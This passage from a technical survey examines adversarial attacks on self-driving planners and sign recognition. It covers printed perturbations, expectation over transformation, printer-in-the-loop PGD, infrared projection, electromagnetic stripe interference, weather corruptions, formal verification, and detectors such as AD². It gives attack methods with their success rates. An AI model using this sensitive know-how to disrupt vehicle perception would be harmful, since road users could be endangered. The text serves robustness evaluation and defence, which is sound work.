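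On GTRS-DP, reusing one perturbation for every frame lowered the PDM Score to 0.19, slightly below the 0.20 reached with a new perturbation for each frame. It also sent the car off the road in 68.9% of cases, compared with 51.7%. The per-frame attacker could have chosen the same perturbation every time, so 20 steps did not find the worst case for the score. DERAIL maximises its own loss rather than the score, which may explain part of the gap.

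Because of all these faults, DERAIL's results underestimate what a white-box attacker could do on the benchmark. In a test of a defence, the same faults would make the defence look better than it is. A mediocre attack can be enough to show that a planner is vulnerable, but showing that it is robust requires the best attacks available, several random starting points and an objective aimed at unsafe driving.

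### What formal verification adds

Formal verification replaces the search for a bad input with a proof that covers all of them. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states the property as

x ∈ X ⇒ F(x) ∈ A,

which means that for every image x in a set X, the network's output F(x) lies in an allowed set A. X can be a norm ball around one image, and A could be all steering angles that keep the car in its lane.

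A common method, bound propagation, calculates bounds on the values that each unit of the network can take. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.3 and 0.4, its output lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The method passes such ranges through all the layers to the output. Simple versions can give ranges that are far too wide, because they ignore how values depend on each other. If a and b are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, then a − b is always zero, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. Better versions keep track of some of these dependencies.

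An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case steering change, and a proof gives an upper bound. If an attack moves the steering by 0.3 degrees and a proof shows that no perturbation can move it by more than 0.7, the true maximum lies between the two. With a tolerance of 0.8 degrees, the car is safe in that frame. If the upper bound were 2 degrees instead, these results would not establish whether the car is safe.

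Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this to four small networks that steer a simulated car. They rejected pixel norm balls, because a ball large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera could produce. Instead, they rendered each position on the route in clear conditions and again in fog, at night or with a low sun, and blended the two pictures:

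x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

The proof then only has to cover one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of independent pixel values. For each position, it bounds the steering change at every disturbance strength.

To decide how much change is safe, Ghalan and colleagues calculated how far a constant steering error Δδ moves the car sideways in T seconds:

y = v² T² Δδ / (2B),

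where v is the speed and B the distance between the axles. A car 2.16 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.67 metres to spare on each side. At 20 miles per hour, this gave a tolerance of 0.84 degrees, which corresponds to an error lasting about 1.85 seconds. They fitted that duration to the car's behaviour on one simulated road and reused it on another. If the duration stayed the same, doubling the speed would cut the tolerance to a quarter.

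Without any further driving, the method identified conditions under which the networks trained only on clear images failed. It also gave preliminary evidence of failures at intermediate strengths, which tests at full strength would have missed. On one road, a calculation covered all strengths at 133 positions in minutes, whereas testing every combination of ten strengths per position would take 10¹³³ runs.

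The proof covers blends of two pictures, and an equal blend of day and night may not look like dusk. The four networks are also tiny and control only steering. The smallest has 5,152 units and takes an image of 84 × 28 pixels. Ghalan and colleagues trained them to imitate larger networks because the calculation requires more computation as networks grow, and the proof does not apply to those larger networks.

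A study can also use a verification tool and prove very little. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used the verification tool Marabou on a parking planner that takes 61 lidar distances instead of camera images. They proved that the planner would not produce any of six kinds of dangerous command in three risky situations. But each situation was a single recorded input, so running the network once on each would have given the same information.

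To test noisy inputs, Bellotti and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples at each noise level. In one situation, up to 11% of the samples produced a dangerous command. They left proofs over whole ranges of inputs to future work.

For a planner that selects among trajectories, the natural property to prove is that some safe candidate outscores every unsafe one for all images within the budget. The formula m / (2L) gives a crude proof of this when combined with a similar limit on how fast the features change with the pixels. For large networks, that limit is usually so loose that the guaranteed budget would probably be far below one intensity level.

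## Testing whether small changes survive printing, distance and camera processing

Unlike digital noise, a pattern placed in the scene has to survive printing, distance and camera processing before it reaches the planner. Changes of a few intensity levels have done so in still photographs taken at close range, but no published test seems to show that they can mislead a planner in a moving car.

### From the printer to the planner's input

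Printers cannot reproduce every colour in an image file. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the error of one printer by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Raising a mid-grey by eight levels, from 120 to 128, produces a difference of about 3 on this scale, so the median printing error was more than four times as large.

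An error of that size does not necessarily erase a pattern, because if the printer makes two neighbouring cells too dark by the same amount, the difference between them survives. But the printer also made colours duller, reducing their average strength from 60.1 to 32.7, so many colour differences would shrink by about half. An attacker can allow for this by restricting the optimisation to colours the printer can produce. When Shrestha and colleagues did this, the simulated attack became stronger on three of six image-labelling networks.

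The later stages weaken a faint pattern in different ways:

| Stage | Effect on a printed change of eight levels |
|---|---|
| Lighting | With a quarter of the light and the same exposure, the change shrinks to about four levels after tone mapping |
| Distance | Each camera pixel averages a larger area of the print |
| Motion blur | At 50 km/h with a 10-millisecond exposure, a sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side smears across about four pixels |
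| Sensor noise | Adds about one level by day and five at night in the earlier example |
| Colour processing | Each sensor pixel measures one colour, so colours that alternate from pixel to pixel blend together |
| Compression | JPEG discards faint, fine detail |
| Resizing | Alpamayo 1.5's software shrinks the frame by a factor of about 3.3 in each direction |

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much of their effect visible patches lose when they are printed and captured by a camera. They used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and a camera half a metre from each of five objects. The average confidence of two object detectors was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted in by software and 0.90 with the printed patch, so the printed patch lost more than three quarters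 of the effect.

The study also found that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. That figure is a poor measure of printing's effect, because 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart.

### What distance does to the pattern

The earlier formula for a sign's width in the image, f·L/D, shows how much of a pattern's detail can reach the camera. A full-HD camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sees about 88 degrees from side to side. For a sign 0.75 metres wide, it gives these sizes:

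| Distance | Width in the camera frame | Width after shrinking the frame to 576 pixels | Width of sign covered by one network pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 75 pixels | 22.5 pixels | 3.3 cm |
| 20 m | 37.5 pixels | 11.3 pixels | 6.7 cm |
| 30 m | 25 pixels | 7.5 pixels | 10 cm |

Suppose someone prints 256 × 256 cells on the sign and makes each one eight levels lighter or darker at random. At 10 metres, each camera pixel averages about 3.4 × 3.4 cells, which leaves a typical change of 2.3 levels. At 30 metres the change is 0.8 levels in the camera frame and 0.2 in the network's input. The fine detail of a calculated pattern would average out in much the same way.

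Averaging does not remove patterns made of larger cells. For a single known distance, the attacker can print cells that each fill one pixel of the network's input. To first order, the image of the sign is Mx + b, where x is the printed pattern, b is the background and M gives the contribution of each printed cell to each pixel. If g is the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the pixels, the largest effect of a printed change of at most ε is

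ε‖Mᵀg‖₁.

When each printed cell contributes to only one pixel, and the printer and lens are perfect, the printed pattern can have the same effect as the best digital noise confined to the sign. Distance is therefore a much bigger obstacle for an attacker who doesn't know it, or who needs one pattern to work at many distances. A car at 50 km/h takes 1.4 seconds to go from 30 metres to 10 metres from the sign. In that time the sign triples in width in the image, so a cell that filled one pixel grows to fill nine.

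The attacker also controls very little of the image. At 30 metres the sign covers about 56 of the 184,320 pixels in the network's input, or 0.03%. If the planner were equally sensitive to every pixel, eight levels of noise on the sign would have about 1/3,300 of the effect of eight levels over the whole frame. A planner is probably more sensitive to a sign than to the sky, so the real reduction should be smaller. An evaluator can estimate the actual fraction by adding up the absolute gradient values inside the sign and dividing by the total for the frame.

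### The dispute over printed examples

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first well-known test in 2016, in the same study that used a limit of 16 levels for most of its experiments. According to Shepherd's *Three Paper Thursday*, they printed ordinary and altered photographs in pairs and photographed the sheets with a phone. Their software used QR codes on the paper to cut out each picture and pass it to the classifier. Many of the altered pictures still fooled the classifier. But they photographed each sheet almost head-on, and the software returned each picture to its original size, so the test barely measured the effect of distance.

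Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran the YOLO object detector on the photographs. They used large changes, up to 51 levels for the single-step attack, to give the attacks a good chance of working.

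| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unaltered signs | 65% | 28% |
| Same signs, single-step attack on the detector | 57% | 29% |
| Same signs, iterative attack on the detector | 29% | 27% |
| 30 other unaltered signs | 67% | 30% |
| Same 30 signs, single-step attack on a sign classifier | 47% | 7% |
| Same 30 signs, iterative attack on a sign classifier | 40% | 20% |

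The iterative attack on the detector more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres but made no real difference at 1.5 metres. However, the detector missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. The single-step attack on the classifier worked better at the longer distance. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's coarser pattern, which fits the geometry above. Their results show that a pattern works best at a particular distance, which is not always the shortest.

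The distances were also short. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, so photographing it from 0.5 and 1.5 metres is like photographing a 0.75-metre sign from about 1.8 and 5.4 metres. To test a real approach, the researchers fixed posters to a stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one case it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. The researchers suggested that a majority vote over several frames would correct such errors, and asked whether anyone could build a pattern that fooled the detector under most viewing conditions.

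A similar dispute followed over RP2, the attack that disguises its pattern as graffiti. According to Shepherd, RP2's posters fooled a sign classifier every time, even when the camera was in a moving car. When Lu and three colleagues ran two standard object detectors on images and videos of the same signs, the attack never succeeded. The classifier was given pictures cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene.

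### Optimising over many viewing conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that one pattern can work from many angles if the attack takes those angles into account. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered texture x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[distance between t(x′) and t(x)].

Here t is a randomly chosen view, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, P is the classifier's probability for that label, and E is the average over all views. The number λ sets the penalty for visible change. At each step the attack draws several views with different rotation, lighting, noise and printing error, calculates a gradient for each, and follows the average gradient.

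A classifier labelled a turtle 3D-printed with this method as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, and as a turtle in only two. It labelled a baseball designed to be mistaken for espresso as "espresso" in 59 photographs and as a baseball in ten. It always labelled the unaltered objects correctly.

These results resolved much of the objection about angles but less of the one about distance. The simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, while a car's distance from an object changes by a factor of three as it approaches from 30 to 10 metres. Athalye and colleagues also found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions. Some of their altered objects looked unchanged, but others had noticeable patterns.

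The weighted sum shows why a pattern needs a larger perturbation to work over a wider range of distances. Suppose the pattern has to work in K views whose gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The smallest L2 perturbation that works in every view is then √K times as large as for a single view, so nine such views would require three times the perturbation. Neighbouring views usually have similar gradients, so a narrow range of distances requires a smaller increase.

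In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled the detector Faster R-CNN with a tiny change to a single image of a stop sign. They then filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and calculated patterns meant to work on all of them. Every pattern that worked across the videos was plainly visible, even when they penalised large changes.

Halving the resolution of the attacked images and then enlarging them again restored detection in all ten images that had small, single-image perturbations. With the first of the large patterns, it raised the number of detections only from 1 to 8 in 110 images. The small perturbations evidently depended on fine detail that a camera could easily lose.

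Finally, they printed three altered stop signs and drove past them. The detector found the two less extreme signs about as often as an ordinary stop sign nearby. It found the most extreme one in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for the ordinary sign. The gap was much wider with trees in the background, at 13 of 77 frames compared with 71 of 77. The ordinary sign was only 20 inches wide and the altered ones were 30, which probably made the attack look weaker than it was.

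### Putting the printer and camera inside the attack

These early attacks simulated the printer and camera only roughly, if at all. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024), which came mainly from Intel, used the real devices instead.

Let d stand for printing an image, photographing it and cropping the photograph. The classifier's output is then f(d(x + δ)), and nobody can calculate the gradient of a printer. Xu and colleagues printed the altered image at each step, photographed it and calculated the gradient for the pixels of the photograph. They then applied that gradient to the image file as if the two were the same. In effect, they replaced d(x + δ) with

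x + δ + C,

where C is the measured difference between the photograph and the file, treated as a constant. This shortcut, the straight-through estimator, works because brightening a pixel in the file normally brightens the same place in the photograph. PGD needs only the sign of each gradient value, so the exact amount of brightening does not matter. A badly aligned crop can still give wrong signs.

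The test used six ordinary photographs, an office laser printer, a handheld iPhone and ResNet-50, a common image classifier. PGD took 12 steps of one level each. The table shows how many of the six images the classifier still labelled correctly.

| Limit, in levels | Ordinary PGD, image file | Ordinary PGD, photograph | PGD with photographs, image file | PGD with photographs, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
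| 0 (no attack) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

With changes limited to four levels, the classifier still classified three of the six printed images correctly after ordinary PGD, and none after PGD with real photographs. This is good evidence that a change of four levels can survive a printer and a camera, but weak evidence of how often it does, because the two methods differ by only three images. Even if the six images were a random sample, success on all five that the classifier had originally recognised would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

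The test conditions were also much easier than those on a road. The researchers took 113 photographs of 113 printouts, one for each step of each attack, so they judged each finished pattern from a single photograph and did not photograph it again from another position or with another phone. The patterns seem to be closely fitted to the equipment, since the classifier still labelled half of the images correctly when it received the files directly. An attacker using this method against a car would need its planner's weights and repeated access to images from the same type of camera.

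Their other experiment used the CARLA driving simulator. Each of 20 scenes contained a rectangular surface showing city art, and the attack could change only that surface. At each step, CARLA rendered the scene and a simpler program supplied the gradient. The attack targeted a Faster R-CNN model trained to detect vehicles and pedestrians. The score, AP50, accounts for both missed objects and false detections, and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

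| Change to the surface | AP50 | False detections in the background | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.29% | 15 | 306 |
| Up to 2 levels | 33.20% | 44 | 342 |
| Up to 4 levels | 17.12% | 86 | 391 |
| Up to 8 levels | 4.22% | 110 | 436 |
| Unlimited | 0.00% | 157 | 476 |
| Unlimited, without simulator images in the attack | 38.73% | 16 | 314 |

Despite the drop from 43.29% to 4.22%, the detector still found many of the objects it had found before. Missed objects rose by 130 from an already high number. Much of the drop came from false detections, which might make a car brake unnecessarily.

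This experiment involved no printing or movement. A simulated camera has no handheld shake and may produce almost the same image every time, which makes it easier to fit a pattern to that image. The setup was based on a benchmark for overhead object detection, so the views may not resemble those from a car. The experiment did not include a planner, so the result does not show what a vehicle would do.

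The last row of the table shows that an unlimited pattern calculated without the simulator's images did less damage than a two-level pattern calculated with them. This matters for the older dispute because some of the failures of 2017 may have come from poor attacks rather than from any protection that distance and cameras provide. An evaluator who finds that a digital perturbation fails once printed has learned little about an attacker who includes the camera in the calculation.

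### Newer tests on paper and on signs

No direct replication of the experiment by Xu and colleagues seems to have appeared by December 2026. In the closest test of faint printed changes, *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked six models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They altered 500 images of empty bubbles to make the models read them as filled, then printed the images on a laser printer and scanned them. The table gives the share of the scanned images that each model still read correctly as empty.

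| Model | 8 levels, file | 8 levels, printed | 16 levels, file | 16 levels, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Small convolutional network | 45% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 98% | 0% | 96% |
| Twins (transformer) | 0% | 84% | 0% | 84% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 100% | 97% | 0% | 14% |

At 16 levels, every attack succeeded on every image file, but printing removed all or nearly all of the effect on three of the six models. The linear model, a weighted sum like the one in the earlier examples, remained the most vulnerable. A model's vulnerability to a digital attack poorly predicted its vulnerability to the printed version.

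These attacks did not account for the printer or the network that removed noise from each scan, so they resemble the ordinary PGD in the study by Xu and colleagues. Better attacks might do more damage, but a flat sheet in a scanner has none of the changes in distance and light that a road sign has. Oddly, the accuracy of Twins stayed at about 84% for every limit from 4 to 64 levels. Testing a printed random pattern would have shown whether the calculated direction affected this result.

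Recent work on traffic signs mostly uses visible changes. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested printed signs with patches along their edges, photographed from several distances and angles, and the attack's success rate fell as the distance grew. The signs were on A4 paper, so the test exaggerates the effect of a given distance. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also tested whether a vehicle would stop for a false stop sign, with ten runs per attack from random starting positions. The vehicle recognised the false sign from an older attack only at short range, too late to affect its decision, but recognised the one from the new attack from much farther away.

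*AdvScene* (2026) criticises most physical studies for testing a few separate distances or viewpoints instead of the continuous range found in a real scene. This matters for a planner because a pattern that works at 10 and 20 metres might fail at 15, and a few correct frames may be enough for the car to brake.

There is also little evidence on visibility. Mahmood and colleagues judge, without a test with observers, that changes of eight levels are imperceptible on a screen and changes of 16 are imperceptible in print, because printing adds visible noise. Xu and colleagues likewise present their printed images as examples of imperceptible changes. A driver passing a sign has less time to look than a reader of either paper, but may see it in much better light.

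### An experiment that would settle the matter for a planner

The experiment needs a closed track, a planner whose weights are available, and the camera and image processing that the planner normally uses. The printed object should be something that affects the planner's choice of path, and it should be large enough that the attack has a reasonable chance of working. A poster two metres wide on the back of a stationary van would span 200 camera pixels at 10 metres and 67 at 30 metres.

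The evaluator would first calculate a pattern over recorded approaches at many distances and in different light, with a loss that rewards driving on towards the van. They would then refine it with photographs of real prints, as Xu and colleagues did, and make no further changes before the test. The test itself should take place on other days and use a second camera of the same model. Four posters would separate the possible explanations:

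| Poster on the van | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Plain | How often the planner fails without an attack |
| Random pattern with the same cell size and an eight-level limit | Whether any faint pattern has the same effect |
| Calculated pattern with an eight-level limit | Whether a small calculated change survives |
| Calculated pattern with no limit | Whether the attack method works at all in this setup |

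At first, a human could drive while the planner only records its planned paths. An approach to the van would count as a failure if the planner still planned to drive on at the last point where braking could prevent a collision. The planner could then drive the car towards a foam copy of the van to provide a closed-loop result.

The number of approaches has to be large enough for a negative result to mean something. If an attack never succeeds in n independent trials, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

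1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Shrestha and colleagues had no successes with their printed decals, and this formula gave an upper limit of 13.3% on the success rate, which corresponds to 21 trials. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, which is below that limit, so the printed test could not rule it out. Ruling out a success rate above 5% takes 59 approaches without a success, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. Frames from the same approach are too similar to count as separate trials.

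Whether people can see the change needs to be tested separately. Observers could look at a plain poster and an altered one from a driver's position and say which is altered. If they are right about half the time, they are guessing.

If the unlimited pattern misled the planner but the eight-level pattern did not mislead it in 299 approaches, that would be strong evidence that faint printed changes are not a practical threat to this planner. If the eight-level pattern caused far more failures than the random one, distance and camera processing would not be enough to protect the planner. Repeating the test at 16, 32 and 64 levels would show how strong a printed pattern must be to make the planner fail, and whether people can see a pattern that strong.

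## Comparing small pixel noise with other ways to disturb the cameras

Evaluators test small pixel noise partly because it is easy to calculate and to limit. A planner's cameras also face stickers, interference, bad weather and dirt, most of which change pixel values by far more than eight levels. Of the four readings of a perturbation discussed earlier, only the worst-case probe fits a norm ball well, so an evaluator with another concern may learn more from a different test.

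| Disturbance | What reaches the image | Within a budget of eight levels? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel noise | Faint changes to every value | Yes, by definition | The camera feed, and usually the model's weights |
| Visible patch | Strong changes in a small area | No | A place in the scene |
| Electromagnetic interference | Coloured horizontal strips | Rarely | A transmitter close to the camera |
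| Sound that disturbs the image stabiliser | Blur across the frame | Only where the image is smooth | A sound source within range |
| Projected or infrared light | Brighter or tinted areas | Only if the light is very weak | A line of sight to the object or the camera |
| Weather, glare and dirt | Lower contrast, bright areas or hidden objects | Only in very mild cases | None |
| Perception errors | Nothing, because the error arises after the image | Does not apply | None |

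Ordinary bad weather lies a long way outside the norm ball. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulates fog with the formula

new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · 255 · M,

where α is the opacity, between 0.4 and 0.8, and M is a smooth random pattern between 0 and 1. Suppose M is 0.5 around a white lane marking of level 230 on a road of level 120. At the lowest opacity, the marking darkens by 41 levels and its contrast with the road falls from 110 levels to 66. To keep every possible change within eight levels, the opacity would have to stay below about 0.03.

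The same work simulates glare as a bright spot that adds at least 255 levels at its centre. Even the smallest and weakest version adds more than eight levels to everything within about 395 pixels of the centre. An L-infinity ball large enough to contain this glare would contain every possible image.

### Why most sign attacks failed on commercial cars

DERAIL's simulated patches raised collision rates on recorded scenes, but the best evidence from real vehicles concerns traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial car models. Two of the 30 combinations of attack and system succeeded, a rate of 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. Some attacks worked reliably against a particular system but not across systems.

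One likely reason is that three of the four cars store the position of a recognised sign until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work in every frame of the approach. If the detector misses the sign in 95% of frames, independently from frame to frame, the chance that it misses the sign in all of 40 frames is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The chance is higher if misses tend to occur in runs.

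The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a false sign. If the system recognises the false sign in 5% of frames, it has an 87% chance of recognising it at least once in 40 frames. Reporting only the share of frames in which an attack works can therefore overstate the danger of hidden signs and understate the danger of false ones.

The attacks also had to transfer from research models to private ones. This study tested sign recognition rather than path planning, so its low success rate may not apply to an end-to-end planner that keeps no memory of signs.

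### Coloured strips from electromagnetic interference

An electromagnetic signal can disrupt the transmission of an image from the camera's sensor, so that some rows go missing. After a missing row, the software treats the sensor's green values as red or blue ones and vice versa, which produces coloured horizontal strips in the picture.

In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025), Liao, Yan and colleagues simulated these strips by exchanging colour values in chosen rows. Under their rule, the grey road pixel from the earlier example, with levels of 120, 118 and 115, changes by at most three levels, while a red tail light with levels of 200, 30 and 30 changes by 170. A norm ball could therefore contain a strip across an empty road but not one across a braking car. Real strips may tint grey surfaces more strongly, because a camera normally balances its colours at a later stage.

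To check the simulation, the researchers compared it with 300 photographs from a real attack, with the strips matched in number and position. A dozen object detectors lost similar amounts of accuracy on both sets. Statistical tests found no significant difference, although tests on so few detectors could miss a moderate one.

Liao and colleagues then added strips to street images and ran three networks that detect vehicles and mark the drivable area. One to six strips lowered vehicle-detection accuracy by an average of 10% on city streets and 22% on motorways. With 13 to 20 strips, the losses were 59% and 71%. Accuracy in marking the drivable area fell much less, by 11% to 14% even with the most strips.

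They attribute the larger losses on motorways to the simpler scenes. Another possible reason is that vehicles there are often farther away, so a strip covers more of each one. The experiment had no planner, but in some images a network marked the oncoming lane as drivable. Such an error could be more dangerous than the modest average loss suggests.

### Infrared light that only the camera sees

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which is invisible to people. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs, so that a driver would see an ordinary sign while the camera recorded an altered one. The attack works only if the camera has no infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues report that the cameras in many modern vehicles lack one, partly because a filter makes the camera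 less effective in low light.

In this model, the light raises each colour value by a multiple of the original red value. A multiple of 0.1 adds 12 levels to a red value of 120, so a perturbation can exceed a budget of eight levels and still be invisible to people at the roadside.

The attacker needs to be near the sign and to have either the target network's output scores or a similar network on which to calculate the pattern. In digital tests, patterns calculated on one sign classifier fooled a different one 56% to 77% of the time. The table shows success rates with real signs and cameras.

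| Attacker's goal | Indoors | Outdoors, stationary | Driving at 10 km/h | Driving at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limit that the classifier reads | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Raise the speed limit that the classifier reads | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Make a stop sign look like a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Cause any wrong reading | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
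| Hide the sign | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The stationary figures come from ten patterns per goal, while the driving figures are shares of video frames. The attack that hides signs would probably fail against a car that stores the signs it has detected, since the detector still finds the sign in about one frame in seven at 30 km/h. The false speed limits are more worrying because they appear in nearly every frame.

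Daylight is the main obstacle. The physical tests were done at about 1,000 lux, roughly as bright as an overcast day, and direct sunlight is many times brighter. In the simulation, the success rate for lowering a speed limit fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to 5% at 5,000 lux. The researchers also used their own cameras and fairly small research networks, so the results don't establish how a commercial system would respond.

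### Blur, ghost objects and coloured strips in closed loop

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested whether such disturbances make a simulated car crash. They attacked two planners, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both combine cameras with lidar, but the attacks changed only the camera images. The car drove a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic at 20 frames per second.

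None of the three attacks needs the planner's weights or outputs. Poltergeist blurs the images to simulate sound disturbing the motion sensors of an image stabiliser. SNAL adds faint ghost objects from previously collected data and is the only one of the three with a norm limit, an L-infinity limit of four or eight. The third attack adds coloured strips using the method of Liao and colleagues.

Each cell in the table gives three driving scores, defined as in Bench2Drive: one each for when the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame and every eleventh frame.

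| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | 0.1, 18.0, 36.0 | 1.5, 26.1, 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, limit of 4 | 23.4, 1.1, 60.0 | 70.0, 70.0, 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, limit of 8 | 5.4, 21.6, 60.0 | 50.0, 35.0, 42.0 |
| Strips, low severity | 13.0, 13.0, 60.0 | 70.0, 100, 60.0 |
| Strips, medium severity | 69.9, 100, 21.6 | 100, 42.0, 70.0 |
| Strips, high severity | 0.3, 100, 21.6 | 60.0, 12.6, 100 |

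Continuous blur did the most damage overall. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck 65% of the way along the route. Interfuser completed only 9% of the route and spent 45% of its driving outside its lanes. Transfuser's score of 0.3 under severe strips reflects a different failure, in which the car got stuck after about three metres without hitting anything.

Most of the other differences in the table are too uncertain to interpret. Each setting seems to have been tested only once, on one route, and a single collision with another vehicle lowers a score from 100 to 60. Interfuser did better in three of the attacked runs than in its normal run, where it had no infractions but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

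Sahu and colleagues conclude that the ghost objects do more damage at the higher limit. Interfuser's average score falls from 61 to 42 when the limit rises from four to eight, but Transfuser's stays at about 28 or 29. A control with the same pixel changes in shuffled positions would show whether the ghost objects matter at all. A run with black images would also be useful, because the lidar still works and may be enough for some of the driving.

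The researchers also propose AD², a detector for altered images. It takes the current and previous frames from three cameras, and a small network reduces each image to 64 features. One part checks whether the images from different cameras are consistent with each other, and another checks whether the current and previous frames are consistent. The detector then classifies the current images as normal or as altered by one of the three attacks.

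AD² classified all 4,450 test examples correctly, including the faint ghost objects, while CyberDet, an existing detector, reached 98.1%. AD² is also smaller and faster, with 1.1 million parameters compared with CyberDet's 23.5 million, and it takes 0.16 milliseconds per example instead of 0.26. These results support the earlier suggestion that software may easily detect noise that people overlook.

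The perfect score has limits. The researchers trained AD² on the same three attacks they tested it on, and they did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. Two simpler methods that learned only what normal images look like detected the blur but could not reliably separate the other two attacks from normal images. AD² raised no false alarms on the 1,780 normal examples in the test, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.17%, which at 20 frames per second would mean a false alarm every 30 seconds. Fog or a dirty lens might trigger more.

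### Weather, glare and dirt

Natural disturbances need no attacker, and a car that drives for long enough will encounter most of them. The benchmark nuScenes-C applies 27 kinds of image corruption, each at five strengths, to recorded drives. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports the collision rates of planned paths under three of these corruptions. The planner SparseDrive averaged 0.30% in snow, 0.31% in rain and 0.36% in fog. GraphWorld's own planner averaged 0.16% to 0.17% in all three, about twice its rate of 0.08% on clear images.

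These rates are much lower than DERAIL's, partly because most recorded scenes contain little for the car to hit. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames, so a rate of 0.17% is about ten frames. A doubling is hard to interpret with so few cases.

Different corruptions also affect the same planner differently. In *RoCA* (2025), a small version of SparseDrive had a collision rate of 0.15% in low light and 0.37% with motion blur. Further training on images with the same corruption cut the motion-blur rate to 0.12%. In low light, it slightly reduced the distance from the human path but raised the collision rate to 0.23%, so path error was again a poor guide to safety.

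An evaluator should also test several strengths of a disturbance, because a planner can fail suddenly as the strength increases. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) shows one scene under increasing blur. One planner's PDM Score, here out of 100, falls gradually from 94 on the clear image to 86 at a blur radius of 5, but at a radius of 6 the planned path leaves the road. A second planner stays above 91 throughout. The researchers chose the scene because it shows this contrast, so it does not indicate how common such sudden failures are.

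The location of the disturbance in the image may matter too. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tests driving vision-language-action models with image degradation placed at controlled locations. Dirt placed at random may not cover a hazard that takes up only a small part of the image, and so may make the planner look safer than it is.

Sunny and rainy recordings usually show different roads, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the weather. *The Constant Eye* (2026) uses an image generator to change a scene's lighting or weather while keeping the road layout almost the same. The end-to-end planners it tested were fragile under these changes.

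A planner might also adapt while it drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adapted six planners to images with very strong Gaussian noise. On average, this reversed only 36% of the loss in path accuracy and 30% of the increase in collision rate.

### Errors that a working detector might make

Even a good object detector sometimes misplaces an object, misses one or detects one that isn't there, and a modular planner has to handle these errors. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2025) tested a planner against such errors directly, without changing any pixels.

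They first trained a network to imitate the mistakes of a given object detector. It takes the true positions of all objects and a map, and produces a list of detections with realistic errors. A set of hidden numbers determines which errors occur, and each of them normally follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The attack then searches for hidden numbers z that make the planner's path collide with something, under the limit

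|z − μ| ≤ κσ for every hidden number,

where κ sets how unusual the errors may be. A further term in the search favours likely errors.

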